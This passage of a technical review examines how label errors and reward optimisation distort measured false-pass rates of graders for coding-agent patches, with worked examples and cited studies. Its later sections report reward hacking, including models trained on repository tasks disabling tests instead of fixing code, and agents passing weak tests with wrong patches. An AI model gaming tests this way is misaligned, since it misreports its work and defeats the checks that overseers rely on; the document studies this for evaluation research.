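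The people rechecking patches should follow rules written before anyone saw the grader's results. Otherwise they may interpret an unclear requirement in whichever way makes the grader look right. They also shouldn't know the grader's verdict or which patches are in dispute, so the organiser should mix disputed patches with undisputed ones.

### Keeping uncertain patches in the results

An "uncertain" label is useful only if the evaluator reports how the grader judged those patches. For example, the evaluator might report that the grader passed 20 of 100 patches labelled wrong and 40 of another 50 labelled uncertain.

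| Treatment of the 50 uncertain patches | False-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Leave them out, or count them all as correct | 20 of 100 = 20% |
| Count them all as wrong | 60 of 150 = 40% |
| Count as wrong only the 10 that the grader failed | 20 of 110 = 18% |
| Count as wrong only the 40 that the grader passed | 60 of 140 = 43% |

Leaving out the uncertain patches gives the same false-pass rate as labeling them all correct. For tests that return equivocal results, the FDA suggests calculating performance twice, counting those results first as positive and then as negative. Here, labeling the uncertain patches all one way and then all the other gives false-pass rates of 20% and 40%, but the rate could be anywhere from 18% to 43%, depending on which of them are wrong.

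A wide range like this is inconvenient, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty in the labels. Wu and colleagues recommend publishing disputed cases with the reasons for the dispute, such as an underspecified issue, an invalid test input, an unreliable test environment or an incidental choice in the reference fix. A written reason also discourages annotators from choosing "uncertain" just to avoid investigating a patch.

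### Disagreements that a vote can't settle

Annotators may disagree about what a patch does or about what it should do. If two of them disagree about whether a patch to `split_bill` returns `[35, 33, 33]` for 101 cents, one is mistaken, and running the function will show which. If they agree on the output but disagree about whether the first person may pay both leftover cents, possibly neither is mistaken, because the issue doesn't specify who should pay them.

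When five annotators split three to two over what the project requires, the vote shows which reading more of them prefer. A larger panel would measure that preference more precisely, but it still wouldn't show what the project requires. The Dawid–Skene method, which estimates each annotator's error rate, would count the minority's judgments as errors and give those annotators less weight on other patches too.

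Asking annotators to look again can help distinguish the two kinds of disagreement. When Le and colleagues did this, most of the dissenters who replied changed their answers, which suggests they had made mistakes. One still objected to a small difference, and another vote on that patch would only have shown how many people cared about that difference.

An unresolved requirement usually affects every patch for the same issue. In the Django task about database passwords, the labels of 25 patches depend on whether Django has to accept a password that isn't text. If annotators vote on each patch separately, they may give different labels to patches that behave identically. It is better to settle the question once, preferably by asking the maintainers, and apply the answer to all 25. If nobody can answer it, the organiser can give each patch a label for each reading of the requirement, or mark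 them all "uncertain".

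## How label errors distort a measured false-pass rate

Some labels will be wrong no matter how an evaluator combines the annotators' judgments. These errors bias a grader's measured false-pass rate rather than averaging out. They can make a good grader look five times worse than it is, or hide more than half of a poor grader's mistakes.

### When label errors are independent of the grader

Five quantities determine the rate that the evaluator observes:

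- *w* is the share of patches that are really wrong.
- *a* is the chance that a correct patch gets the label "wrong".
- *b* is the chance that a wrong patch gets the label "correct".
- *F* is the grader's true false-pass rate.
- *T* is the share of correct patches that the grader passes.

If label errors are independent of the grader's verdicts, given whether the patch is actually correct, then among wrong patches the grader passes the mislabelled ones at the same rate as the correctly labelled ones. The same holds among correct patches.

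To measure the false-pass rate, the evaluator takes all the patches labelled wrong and counts how many passed. Some of them are wrong patches with the right label. They make up a share *w*(1 − *b*) of all patches, and the grader passes a share *F* of them. The rest are correct patches with a mistaken label. They make up (1 − *w*)*a* of all patches, and the grader passes a share *T* of them. So

observed rate = [*w*(1 − *b*)*F* + (1 − *w*)*aT*] / [*w*(1 − *b*) + (1 − *w*)*a*].

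For example, take 1,000 patches with *w* = 10%, *a* = 3%, *b* = 10%, *F* = 5% and *T* = 95%:

| | Patches | Labelled wrong | Labelled wrong and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really wrong | 100 | 90 | 4.5 |
| Really correct | 900 | 27 | 25.65 |
| Total | 1,000 | 117 | 30.15 |

The observed false-pass rate is 30.15 / 117, or about 26%, although the grader passes only 5% of wrong patches. Even if it passed no wrong patches, the observed rate would be 22%. A perfect grader would have an observed rate of 23%, because it would pass all 27 correct patches mislabelled as wrong.

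The formula is easier to read if *q* stands for the share of "wrong" labels that are mistaken, here 27 of 117, or 23%:

observed rate = (1 − *q*)*F* + *qT*.

The observed rate is a mixture of the false-pass rate and *T*, the pass rate on correct patches. Because *T* is usually close to 1, even a small *q* raises the observed rate a lot. The chance of missing a wrong patch, *b*, hardly matters here. If the annotators caught every wrong patch, the observed rate would fall only from 26% to 24%.

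The next table keeps *F* at 5%, *T* at 95% and *b* at 10%, and varies the other two quantities.

| Share of patches that are wrong | Observed rate if *a* = 1% | Observed rate if *a* = 3% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 6% | 8% |
| 20% | 9% | 16% |
| 10% | 13% | 26% |
| 5% | 21% | 40% |
| 2% | 37% | 61% |

The same grader with the same annotators therefore looks worse as coding agents improve, because wrong patches become rarer while correct patches are still sometimes mislabelled as wrong. Sampling equal numbers of patches labelled wrong and labelled correct doesn't fix this, because if 23% of all "wrong" labels are mistaken, about 23% of those in the sample will be too.

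Label errors can also reverse the ranking of two graders. Suppose a second grader passes 10% of wrong patches and only 70% of correct ones, so it is worse than the first grader on both measures. On the 1,000 patches above, its observed false-pass rate is 24%, slightly better than the first grader's 26%. Passing a correct patch that was mislabelled as wrong counts as a false pass, so a grader can lower its observed rate by rejecting more patches, whether correct or wrong.

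Label errors distort the pass rate on correct patches much less. Of the 883 patches labelled correct, only 10 are actually wrong, so the measured rate would be 94% instead of 95%.

### When the grader and the labels miss the same patches

Suppose that annotators never mislabel a correct patch, but some wrong patches are hard for both the annotators and the grader to detect. Of 100 wrong patches, 20 have a subtle fault. The grader passes all 20 and four others, so its true false-pass rate is 24%. The annotators catch only five of the 20, but they catch all of the other 80.

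| | Wrong patches | Labelled wrong | Labelled wrong and passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle fault | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Other fault | 80 | 80 | 4 |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 9 |

The observed false-pass rate is 9 / 85, or 10.6%. The annotators missed 15 wrong patches, all of which the grader had passed, so the count omits 15 of the grader's 24 false passes. If the annotators had missed 15 wrong patches at random, the observed rate would have stayed at about 24%.

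Comparative studies of medical tests run into the same two biases. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* constructs an example in which a new test detects 80% of infected people, and researchers judge it against a reference test that detects only half of them. If the two tests miss people independently, the new test's measured detection rate is still 80%. If their results among infected people have a correlation of 0.4, the measured rate is 96%, so the new test appears to miss 4% of infected people instead of 20%.

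*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that independent errors in the reference commonly make a classifier look worse than it is, while strongly shared errors make it look better. It adds that independence often cannot be assumed, especially if the classifier and the reference rely on the same process. For example, a language-model reviewer and a human annotator rely on the same process when both read the patch without running it.

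Both biases can be present at once. Suppose the sample also includes 900 correct patches in addition to the 100 wrong ones above, and the grader passes 95% of the correct ones. The observed rate is 19% if the annotators mislabel 1% of the correct patches, and 31% if they mislabel 3%. At about 1.8%, the biases cancel and the observed rate equals the true rate, but nobody could tell this from the labels.

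### Correcting for known error rates

If label errors are independent of the grader and the evaluator knows *a*, simple algebra recovers the true rate. Write *L* for the share of all patches labelled wrong, *p* for the share that pass, and *x* for the share that are both labelled wrong and passed. Then

*F* = (*x* − *ap*) / (*L* − *a*).

The other label error rate, *b*, cancels out. In the first example, 117 of 1,000 patches were labelled as wrong, 860 passed, and 30.15 were in both groups. The formula gives (30.15 − 25.8) / (117 − 30) = 5%, which matches the true false-pass rate. *Correcting Diagnostic Test Sensitivity and Specificity for Patient Misclassifications* derives formulas of this kind for medical tests and compares them with older versions by Gart and Buck and by Staquet and colleagues.

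The trouble is how precisely one has to know *a*:

| Value used for *a* | Corrected false-pass rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 13% |
| 2.5% | 9% |
| 3% (the true value) | 5% |
| 3.5% | about 0% |
| 4% | −5.5% |

To estimate *a* to within half a percentage point when it is around 3%, an evaluator would need annotators to label about 4,500 patches already known to be correct.

The correction also assumes that label errors are independent of the false passes being measured. For the 100 wrong patches with shared blind spots, *a* is zero, so the formula leaves the rate at 10.6%. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* evaluated several correction methods on simulated diagnostic tests whose errors were correlated with those of the reference, and all performed poorly.

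The best-known correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, solves a related problem. It uses a test's known error rates to estimate how common a condition is. The earlier adjustment of METR's acceptance rates, which allowed for maintainers' mistakes in both directions, was an example. Applied to a grader's pass rate, the formula is

share correct = (*p* − *F*) / (*T* − *F*).

Recent papers apply this formula to language models that act as judges. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating *F* and *T* from a calibration set, a sample of human-labelled answers, and reporting the corrected score with a confidence interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimate varies from sample to sample.

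*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) corrected for errors in labels from GPT-5.4, which judged whether pairs of items from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, GPT-5.4 recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of 94 dissimilar pairs similar. The study used these two rates to adjust its results for 65,704 pairs, on the stated assumption that the rates were the same throughout.

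Those three mistakes carry a lot of weight. If the judge called 5% of a large set of pairs similar, the corrected figure would be 2.2%. But three mistakes in 94 are compatible with a true error rate between about 1% and 9%, and at anything above 5% the formula gives a negative answer. (The study replaces negative answers with zero.)

The correction formula does sometimes produce negative rates in practice. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) measured how often language models recommend titles missing from a catalogue. For one catalogue, it had only three labelled titles from which to estimate one of the judge's error rates, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge flagged nothing in a batch where people confirmed 23 defects. With no flags to scale up, the formula returns zero or less whatever the judge's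 error rates are.

The denominator *T* − *F*, known as Youden's *J*, measures how well the grader tells correct patches from wrong ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that *J* must be above zero. A small *J* magnifies every error in the numerator. A grader that passes 90% of correct patches and 80% of wrong ones has a *J* of 0.1, so a one-point error in its measured pass rate shifts the corrected share by ten points.

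### Error rates that change from one agent to another

A grader's error rates can differ between agents, so rates measured on one agent's patches can give a wrong estimate for another's. Suppose an evaluator measures *F* = 20% and *T* = 90% on one agent's patches, then grades a second agent whose wrong patches are subtler. The grader passes half of those wrong patches and still passes 90% of the correct ones. If half of the second agent's patches are correct, the grader passes 70% of all its patches. With the first agent's rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives 0.5 / 0.7, an estimate of 71% correct instead of 50%.

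Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found large differences of this kind on multiple-choice biology questions. With Mistral Large as the judge, *J* was 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one set of error rates for both models can rank the less accurate one higher, with a confidence interval that excludes a tie. In Fiedler's simulations, the shared correction sometimes gave a worse comparison than the judge's raw scores. He recommends measuring *J* separately for each model before sharing a correction, but this requires much of the labelling that sharing was meant to save.

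Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026), in *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, derive the exact bias that results when a judge's accuracy depends on something that differs between agents, such as how many steps they take. This bias can arise even if the judge doesn't know which agent it is grading. They cite an earlier analysis of web agents, which they didn't rerun, where three judges recognised 84% to 88% of successes among the shortest runs but only 18% to 48% among the longest.

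In the paper's test with four partly simulated agents, the shared correction was off by up to 24.5 percentage points and never ranked the agents correctly in 250 attempts. Having people check a random sample of each agent's runs kept the bias below 0.3 percentage points.

### Estimating error rates without trusted labels

Hui and Walter showed in 1980 that the error rates of two imperfect tests can be estimated from their results alone if both are applied to two groups of people with different rates of disease. For patches, the two tests could be a grader and a set of annotators, and the two groups could be patches from a strong agent and patches from a weak one.

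In the following invented example, each agent wrote 2,000 patches:

| | Strong agent | Weak agent |
|---|---|---|
| Grader and annotators both reject | 153 | 725 |
| Only the grader rejects | 187 | 175 |
| Only the annotators reject | 117 | 225 |
| Neither rejects | 1,543 | 875 |

If the evaluator took the labels as the truth, the same grader would appear to have a false-pass rate of 43% on the strong agent (117 of 270) and 24% on the weak one (225 of 950). The rates differ because mistaken "wrong" labels make up a larger share of all "wrong" labels when few patches are really wrong. The method uses this difference.

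Each column adds up to 2,000, so it contains three independent numbers, and the two columns together contain six. There are also six unknowns: the share of wrong patches for each agent, the grader's *F* and *T*, and the annotators' *a* and *b*. If the grader and the annotators both do better than chance, only one set of values reproduces the table. In that solution, 10% of the strong agent's patches and 50% of the weak agent's are wrong, *F* = 20%, *T* = 90%, *a* = 5% and *b* = 10%.

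*Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* lists the three assumptions behind this:

- The groups have different rates of disease. If they didn't, the second column would only repeat the first.
- Each test has the same error rates in both groups.
- The tests err independently, given the truth.

The second assumption is doubtful for patches, because a strong agent's mistakes are probably harder to spot. Suppose the grader passes 50% of the strong agent's wrong patches and 20% of the weak agent's, with everything else as before. The strong agent's column becomes 99, 181, 171 and 1,549. The method then estimates a false-pass rate of 16%, lower than the true rate for either agent. It wrongly attributes some of the grader's errors to the annotators, estimating *a* at 9% rather than 5%, yet its estimates still fit the table perfectly.

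*A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* explains that one group is enough if there is a third test, as in the Dawid–Skene example with Ada, Ben and Cleo. The method still assumes that the tests' errors are independent, which is hard to satisfy with language models. When Ameur and colleagues simulated three judges with increasingly related errors, the average error of the estimates rose from 0.9 to 3.4 percentage points. In the data on web agents, the judges' errors were clearly related, and two of the three judges used the same underlying model.

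Statisticians can add terms for the dependence, but they must choose its form. *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models* concludes from simulations that this choice also affects the estimates. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) models the related answers that one language model gives when asked the same question repeatedly. It contrasts this with methods that use a random sample of trusted labels, whose validity depends on the sampling rather than on assumptions about the model's errors.

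### Reporting a range

When no assumption about the errors is safe, an evaluator can still calculate the lowest and highest rates that the evidence allows.

Suppose the evaluator knows that 15 of the 100 wrong patches with shared blind spots are labelled "correct", but not which 15. The grader passed nine of the 85 labelled wrong. It may have passed anywhere from none to all of the 15 mislabelled patches, so its false-pass rate is between 9% and 24%. The true rate is 24%, well above the 10.6% that the correction gave.

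In the first example, with *w* = 10%, *a* = 3% and *b* = 10%, dropping the assumption of independence leaves a range from 3% to 40%. Even though the evaluator knows all three rates exactly, they can't tell from so wide a range whether the grader is any good. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of methods for imperfect references, describes a method by Emerson and colleagues that also gives an upper and a lower value instead of a single estimate.

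Labels marked "uncertain" also lead to ranges. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 PatchDiff cases and labeled 22 wrong and 51 uncertain, so between 29% (22 of 77) and 95% (73 of 77) of the sampled patches are wrong. If the sample is typical of all 260 flagged patches, and the unflagged ones are correct unless they failed the full test suite, between 11% and 31% of the 877 passing patches are wrong.

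The figures above are the share of passed patches that are wrong. On the same sample, a reviewer that passed 7 of the 22 wrong patches and 30 of the 51 uncertain ones could have a false-pass rate, the share of wrong patches that it passes, anywhere from 16% to 71%. As before, of the uncertain patches, the low end counts as wrong only those the reviewer failed, and the high end only those it passed. More patches of the same kind wouldn't narrow this range.

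A range can also account for patches unlike any that people have labelled. In an example by Ameur and colleagues, 20% of an agent's runs were of a kind missing from the calibration set. The agent's estimated success rate was 44.5% if all those runs had failed and 64.5% if they had all succeeded, a range that included the true rate of 52.5%. Applying the error rates from shorter runs gave 43.1%, which is below the range.

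### Rankings that missing labels can't change

Two graders or agents can sometimes be compared even when the range for each is wide. If two agents propose the same uncertain patch, its label can't affect which one ranks higher. *Decided or Open?* (Nafis, 2026) uses this fact to check rankings in program repair.

He compares rules that choose one patch per bug from the same candidates by measuring how often the chosen patch is correct. For each pair of rules, he calculates the difference in success rates twice, first with every unknown label set against one of the rules and then with every unknown label set in its favour. If both differences have the same sign, no values for the unknown labels could change the winner, and he calls the comparison decided; otherwise it is open.

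Suppose two rules each choose a patch for four bugs. On the first bug, only rule A chooses a patch known to be correct. On the second, both choose the same patch. On the third, A's choice is unreviewed and B's is wrong. On the fourth, B's choice is unreviewed and A's is wrong. A's lead is then between zero and 50 percentage points, so A may be better or the two rules may be tied.

Nafis's main data are 55,466 candidate patches that 14 versions of language models produced for 488 bugs in Defects4J. Only 3.9% of the patches had no label. He trained a rule to select patches and compared it with 16 alternatives. The existing labels decided 12 of the comparisons, but not the four with the rule's closest competitors. The usual convention of counting every unlabelled patch as wrong would have hidden that these four were undecided, giving his rule leads of 1.0, 1.8 and 3.1 points in three of them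 and a tie in the fourth.

More testing can't always settle an open comparison between two rules, because a test can show that a patch is wrong but not that it is correct. Suppose both rules choose the same number of patches already known to be correct. If further tests showed every unlabelled patch to be wrong, the rules would tie, so no amount of testing could put one ahead. This was true of one of the four open comparisons. Three rounds of testing, totalling 34.7 hours of computing, couldn't settle it. Rerunning copies of the developers' fix settled it in 0.8 hours by showing that recorded failures were mistakes and that eight groups of identical patches were correct.

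Further evidence eventually decided all 16 comparisons in favour of Nafis's rule, but four were decided late, and between two and nine wrong labels would be enough to leave each of those undecided again, compared with at least 29 for each of the other 12. The ranges also apply only to these bugs and candidate patches. On two other sets of bugs, the same rule did worse than choosing the patch that models had generated most often.

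Graders, the programs that try to detect wrong patches, can be harder to rank than repair tools. Nafis also looked at ten comparisons between graders on a benchmark of 169 candidate patches for 50 bugs, and none established which grader was better. For one pair, the difference could be anywhere from 11 points in favour of one grader to 42 in favour of the other.

Nafis's data also contain an unusually direct measurement of *a*. Language models often reproduce the developers' fix exactly, and such a copy should pass. On the bugs where both GPT-4 and RepairLLaMA had produced copies, 33.5% of GPT-4's copies were recorded as failing, compared with only 2.5% of RepairLLaMA's. When Nafis reran 80 copies that had been recorded as failing, 71 runs reached a verdict, and 68 of those passed.

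So the error rate of the labels can depend heavily on who wrote the patch. Suppose *a* were 2.5% for one model's patches and 33.5% for another's, with half of each model's patches wrong. A grader with *F* = 5%, *T* = 95% and *b* = 10% would appear to pass 7% of the first model's wrong patches and 29% of the second's. But 29% is probably too high for real patches, because most of the other failures that Nafis rechecked were genuine.

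### Ninety Django patches and three sets of labels

Shen and colleagues' study of Claude reviewers shows how much these errors can matter. The study started with 60 wrong and 30 correct Django patches, where "wrong" meant the patch failed the stronger SWE-ABS tests. The reviewer could read the issue and the project's code and run its own tests, but couldn't see the reference fix or either set of grading tests.

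Rechecking every label after the reviews were collected changed eight patches from wrong to correct and three from correct to wrong. Seven of the eight had failed a test for a detail that the issue doesn't specify, such as the name of a helper function or the wording of a message, and the other had failed a broken test. Each of the three patches relabeled as wrong mishandles an input that the reference fix handles, but no test used that input.

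The false-pass rate of the strongest reviewer, Claude Opus 5.5 at high effort, depends on which labels one believes:

| Labels | False-pass rate |
|---|---|
| Original labels | 55% (33 of 60) |
| Labels after the recheck | 45% (25 of 55) |
| If a fifth of the remaining "wrong" labels are mistaken | 33% |
| Leaving out patches whose failing test the issue may not require | 35% (8 of 23) |

The third figure comes from the mixture formula. Opus accepted 33 of the 35 patches labelled correct, so *T* is 94%. With *q* = 20% and an observed rate of 45%, the formula gives *F* = 33%.

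The counts published by Shen and colleagues imply that all 11 label changes in their recheck favoured Opus at high effort, which had accepted all eight patches relabelled correct and rejected all three relabelled wrong. They point out that the recheck moved labels in both directions, but that did not prevent every change from favouring the reviewer. Opus may have been right each time, and Sonnet and Haiku at high effort had also accepted all eight. But the same pattern would appear if whoever rechecked the labels reasoned like the reviewer, and language models did much of the rechecking. Model agents applied the written rules, each of the three human authors checked 30 patches, and the first author ruled on every proposed change.

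Two of the three authors belong to Trust My Bot, which develops a system that has an AI reviewer check code before it goes into a project, so they have a stake in how such reviewers perform. However, their conclusion that none of the reviewers is a strong safeguard does not promote the product.

The remaining labels are also doubtful. Claude Opus 5.5, one of the models under test, judged whether each issue requires the behaviour checked by the test that the patch fails, and no person reviewed its answers.

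| Does the issue require the tested behaviour? | Wrong patches | Accepted by Opus at high effort |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 6 | 1 |
| Unclear | 14 | 7 |
| No | 32 | 17 |
| Not judged, because no test fails | 3 | 0 |

The 32 patches in the third row probably aren't all correct. Opus accepted only 53% of them, compared with 94% of the patches labelled correct. Either many of them are wrong, or Opus is much more likely to reject a correct patch when it differs from the reference fix. If the 46 patches in the second and third rows count as uncertain, the false-pass rate could be from 3% to 76%.

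The comparison between effort settings also depends on the labels. With the rechecked labels, Opus accepted 67% of the wrong patches at low effort and 45% at high effort, a statistically significant difference. Without the 32 doubtful patches, the rates are 57% and 35%. The gap is still 22 points, but with only 23 patches left it is no longer statistically significant.

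## Whether labelling methods checked on human patches work on patches optimised to pass

An annotator's error rate, like a grader's, can change from one set of patches to another. This matters for coding agents because a grader usually influences the patches they submit. Its verdicts may have been used as rewards in training, or to choose which of the agent's several attempts to submit. Patches produced in either way are reward-optimised. Human developers also run tests before submitting a fix, but they haven't been trained over thousands of rounds to pass them.

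### How the miss rate can rise while the annotators stay the same

Suppose an agent writes wrong patches for 30 tasks, and annotators catch 28 of them, a miss rate of 6.7%. The agent then trains with a grader that notices the same kinds of fault as the annotators. Afterwards it solves 26 of the 28 tasks where the annotators caught its mistakes, and gets the other four of the 30 wrong in the same way as before. The annotators catch two of these four wrong patches and miss two, so their miss rate rises to 50% even though they are just as careful as before.

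Other kinds of training would have had other effects on the same 30 patches:

| Effect of training | Wrong patches caught | Wrong patches missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28 | 2 | 6.7% |
| Removes 26 noticeable faults | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Removes half of each kind | 14 | 1 | 6.7% |
| Removes 14 noticeable faults and both of the others | 14 | 0 | 0% |
| Removes 26 noticeable faults, but replaces ten of them with faults that annotators miss | 2 | 12 | 86% |

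What matters is how well each kind of fault survives. The odds that annotators miss a wrong patch are 2 to 28 before training. Training multiplies these odds by

(share of missed faults that survive) / (share of noticeable faults that survive).

In the second row, all the missed faults survive, but only one in 14 of the noticeable ones does. The odds that a surviving fault is a missed one therefore rise fourteenfold, to 28 to 28.

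The annotators' miss rate rises when the reward misses the same faults they do. It stays the same if the reward removes the faults they catch and the faults they overlook equally, and it falls if the reward catches what they overlook, for instance because it tests inputs they never think of.

In the second row, the agent has improved and writes four wrong patches instead of 30. The annotators still let two through, so half of the wrong patches are now labelled "correct". This makes the measurement less reliable, because a grader that passes those two patches isn't penalised. In the last row, the annotators also let through more wrong patches.

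A reward and a labelling method can miss the same wrong patches even if they have no tests in common. Suppose half of the wrong patches fail on 5% of the inputs that a test generator produces, and the other half fail on 0.05%. A set of 200 random tests misses about 45% of these patches. Suppose the reward then rejects every patch that fails any of 200 random tests from this generator. Nearly all the remaining wrong patches fail on only 0.05% of inputs, so 200 fresh tests miss about 90% of them.

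In one study of search-based repair, extra tests reduced some kinds of fault more than others. Wu and colleagues describe UnsatGuided, which adds generated tests to the ones a repair tool has to satisfy. With these tests, the tool broke existing behaviour less in 16 of 19 relevant cases, but incomplete fixes improved in only two cases and got worse in two others. The generated tests take their expected results from the faulty program, so they help protect behaviour that already works but can also enforce the behaviour that needs to change.

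### Searching, sampling, revising and training

Graders shape patches in several ways, and the evidence about labels doesn't cover them equally.

| Origin of the patch | What the grader does | Evidence about labelling |
|---|---|---|
| Older search-based tools | Tests pick a passing edit out of many small variations | The study with 35 developers, and most studies of automatic checkers |
| Selected from many samples | Tests or a model choose among an agent's attempts | Mostly comparisons with withheld tests |
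| Revised after feedback | The agent changes its patch until a test passes | Comparisons with withheld tests |
| Trained agent | Verdicts change the model itself | Short programs, in one study with human evaluators |

The description "checked on human patches" only partly fits expert review (top row). Le and colleagues had developers review 189 patches, all produced by repair tools that had selected them by running tests. But those tools made small, often crude edits and couldn't learn from one bug how to get past the tests for the next. A language model writes code that resembles a developer's, so its wrong patches are harder to recognise.

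Selecting a passing patch from many attempts can yield a wrong one even without training. Suppose that on a hard task 1% of an agent's attempts are correct, 5% are wrong in a way the grader can't detect, and the rest fail. The agent keeps trying until a patch passes or it runs out of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Submits a correct patch | Submits an undetected wrong patch | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
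| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | 0.2% |

More attempts produce more correct patches, but they also make it likely that a wrong patch passes, and no number of attempts raises the correct share above one in six. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Stroebl and colleagues found such a ceiling on benchmarks of short programs.

Wu and colleagues recount that, in Long and Rinard's study of two search-based repair tools, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. The tools found fewer correct repairs when they could consider a wider range of edits and stopped at an early passing patch.

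Selecting patches with generated tests can also throw away most of the good ones. In an experiment on SWT-Bench, a benchmark for tests that reproduce a reported bug, 47.8% of the patches selected this way passed the benchmark's own tests, but four fifths of the patches that would have passed were discarded.

### Patches revised until a test passes

*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured what happens when an agent revises a patch to satisfy a model-written test. It used the 449 tasks of TDD-Bench Verified, which come from SWE-bench Verified. For each task, one system wrote a patch and another wrote a test from the issue. If the patch failed that test, a model saw the test and the error messages and could change the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds. The benchmark's own tests stayed hidden until the end.

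| Model | Passing the generated test before revision | Of these, failing withheld tests | Passing after revision | Of these, failing withheld tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The totals rise only a little because revision added just 22 passing patches per model. Most of those patches failed the withheld tests, 14 with Claude and 13 with GPT-4o.

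In one case from Django, administration pages displayed stored JSON data in Python's notation instead of JSON's. The generated test checked only one simple value. The revised patch converts values to JSON and passes that test, but when a value can't be converted, it shows the placeholder for an empty field. The withheld test requires the page to show such a value as ordinary text.

The comparison between 22% and 64% exaggerates the harm done by revision. The loop only handled tasks where the first patch failed the generated test, and those tasks are probably harder or have worse generated tests. Ahmed and colleagues also didn't separate faults in the patches from faults in the tests, and the withheld tests can be too strict.

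Eight of the revised Claude patches passed the withheld tests, but one of them had already passed before revision. Two other patches passed before revision and failed afterwards. The loop's net gain was therefore five tasks.

When the model couldn't see the generated test and learned only whether its patch had passed, fewer revised patches passed the test, but 57% to 72% of those that did still failed the withheld tests. Each percentage is based on 14 to 18 patches, so the differences between them mean little.

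Ahmed and colleagues also let the models revise patches against the benchmark's own tests for the issue. Only 5.8% of the passing Claude patches and 11.3% of the passing GPT-4o patches then failed, all because they broke something that had worked before. A better test lets fewer wrong patches through, but the wrong patches that still pass have faults of a kind it doesn't check for.

This study trained neither model, so it shows how feedback changes a patch but can't show whether an agent learns habits that carry over to other tasks.

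### Training on weak tests

Zhang ran the training experiment on programs of a few lines. He trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 250 short Python problems, in two runs that differed only in the tests used as the reward. One run used the problems' original tests, about three per problem, and the other used about a hundred generated tests per problem.

The share of rewarded programs that were wrong did not clearly grow during training, which suggests that the model did not learn to exploit the weak tests. Programs that passed the original tests but failed the larger set made up 14.5% of the rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference within the noise. In two other small models, the share stayed flat or fell. On new problems, the model trained on the weak tests scored only 0.2 percentage points lower than the other model.

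The training method helps to explain this. It compares a group of eight attempts at the same problem and reinforces those with an above-average reward. When a correct program and a wrong one both pass, they receive the same reward, so the method doesn't favour the wrong one. When every passing attempt in a group is wrong, the method rewards only wrong programs. Going by the larger set of tests, this happened in 12% to 14% of the groups in which at least one attempt passed.

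Zhang also found most of the characteristic wrong outputs in samples from the untrained models, so training had apparently kept mistakes the models already made rather than creating new ones.

This is good evidence against the last row of the first table, at least for small models and 400 training steps. It is weaker evidence against the second row, because the false-pass rate can rise even if the share of passing programs that are wrong stays constant. Suppose that share stays at 15%, every program that fails is wrong, and training raises the pass rate from 50% to 70%. Out of every 100 programs, the tests would pass 7.5 of the 57.5 wrong ones (13%) before training and 10.5 of the 40.5 wrong ones (26%) after.

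Zhang also had to label the rewarded programs, which was difficult. He examined all 2,821 programs from the main experiment that passed the weak tests but failed the extra ones. As he and his reviewers wrote more precise rules, the share they could confirm as wrong fell from 69% to 60% and then to 48%. In many of the other cases, the extra tests were faulty or used invalid inputs.

Zhang cites contrary evidence from Egashira and colleagues. In their experiments on arithmetic problems, systematic false passes caused training to stall or collapse, depending on the pattern of the errors. Zhang's own study is a single-author preprint, and he makes no claims about larger models, longer training or whole repositories.

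### How often agents game the tests

A wrong patch can pass because the agent interfered with the tests, wrote code that recognises the test cases, or made what looks like an honest mistake that the tests miss. Annotators need different skills to catch each of these.

Interfering with the tests is the easiest form of cheating to see in a diff. Ahmed and colleagues cite a study by Baker and colleagues in which training frontier models on repository tasks led the models to disable tests instead of improving the code. SWE-bench restores the test files before running them, so editing those files doesn't help an agent pass. *EvilGenie*, another study that Zhang cites, found that language models were good at recognising unambiguous cheating.

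The available rates measure quite different things:

| Setting | Finding |
|---|---|
| Tasks from SWE-bench Verified and R2E-Gym, audited by Rajan | 25% to 28.5% of tasks accept at least one wrong patch |
| A coding environment with planted loopholes, studied by Beigi and colleagues | With true correctness as the reward, cheating fell to 3%, but the model retained the ability |
| Zhang's three small models | A targeted search of the wrongly rewarded programs found no signs of deliberate gaming |

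None of these figures measures how often current agents game the tests of ordinary repository tasks. Rajan's figure, which Zhang reports, covers tasks that could accept a wrong patch, even if no agent ever writes one. Rajan also found that public scores were inflated on such tasks, which suggests that agents do pass them with wrong patches, deliberately or not.

For labelling, honest-looking mistakes are probably the greater problem. Zhang examined one problem on which the weak tests kept rewarding wrong answers and found 55 different programs that were confirmed wrong, so an annotator can't rely on recognising a single trick.

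### Extra code that the tests don't require

Agents' patches also differ from developers' in what they add. In *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) studied 7,660 patches that passed their tasks' tests. The patches came from 18 models, and 6,728 of them were on SWE-bench Verified. The researchers divided each patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, removed one block at a time, and reran the tests. They counted a block as unneeded if the tests still passed without it.

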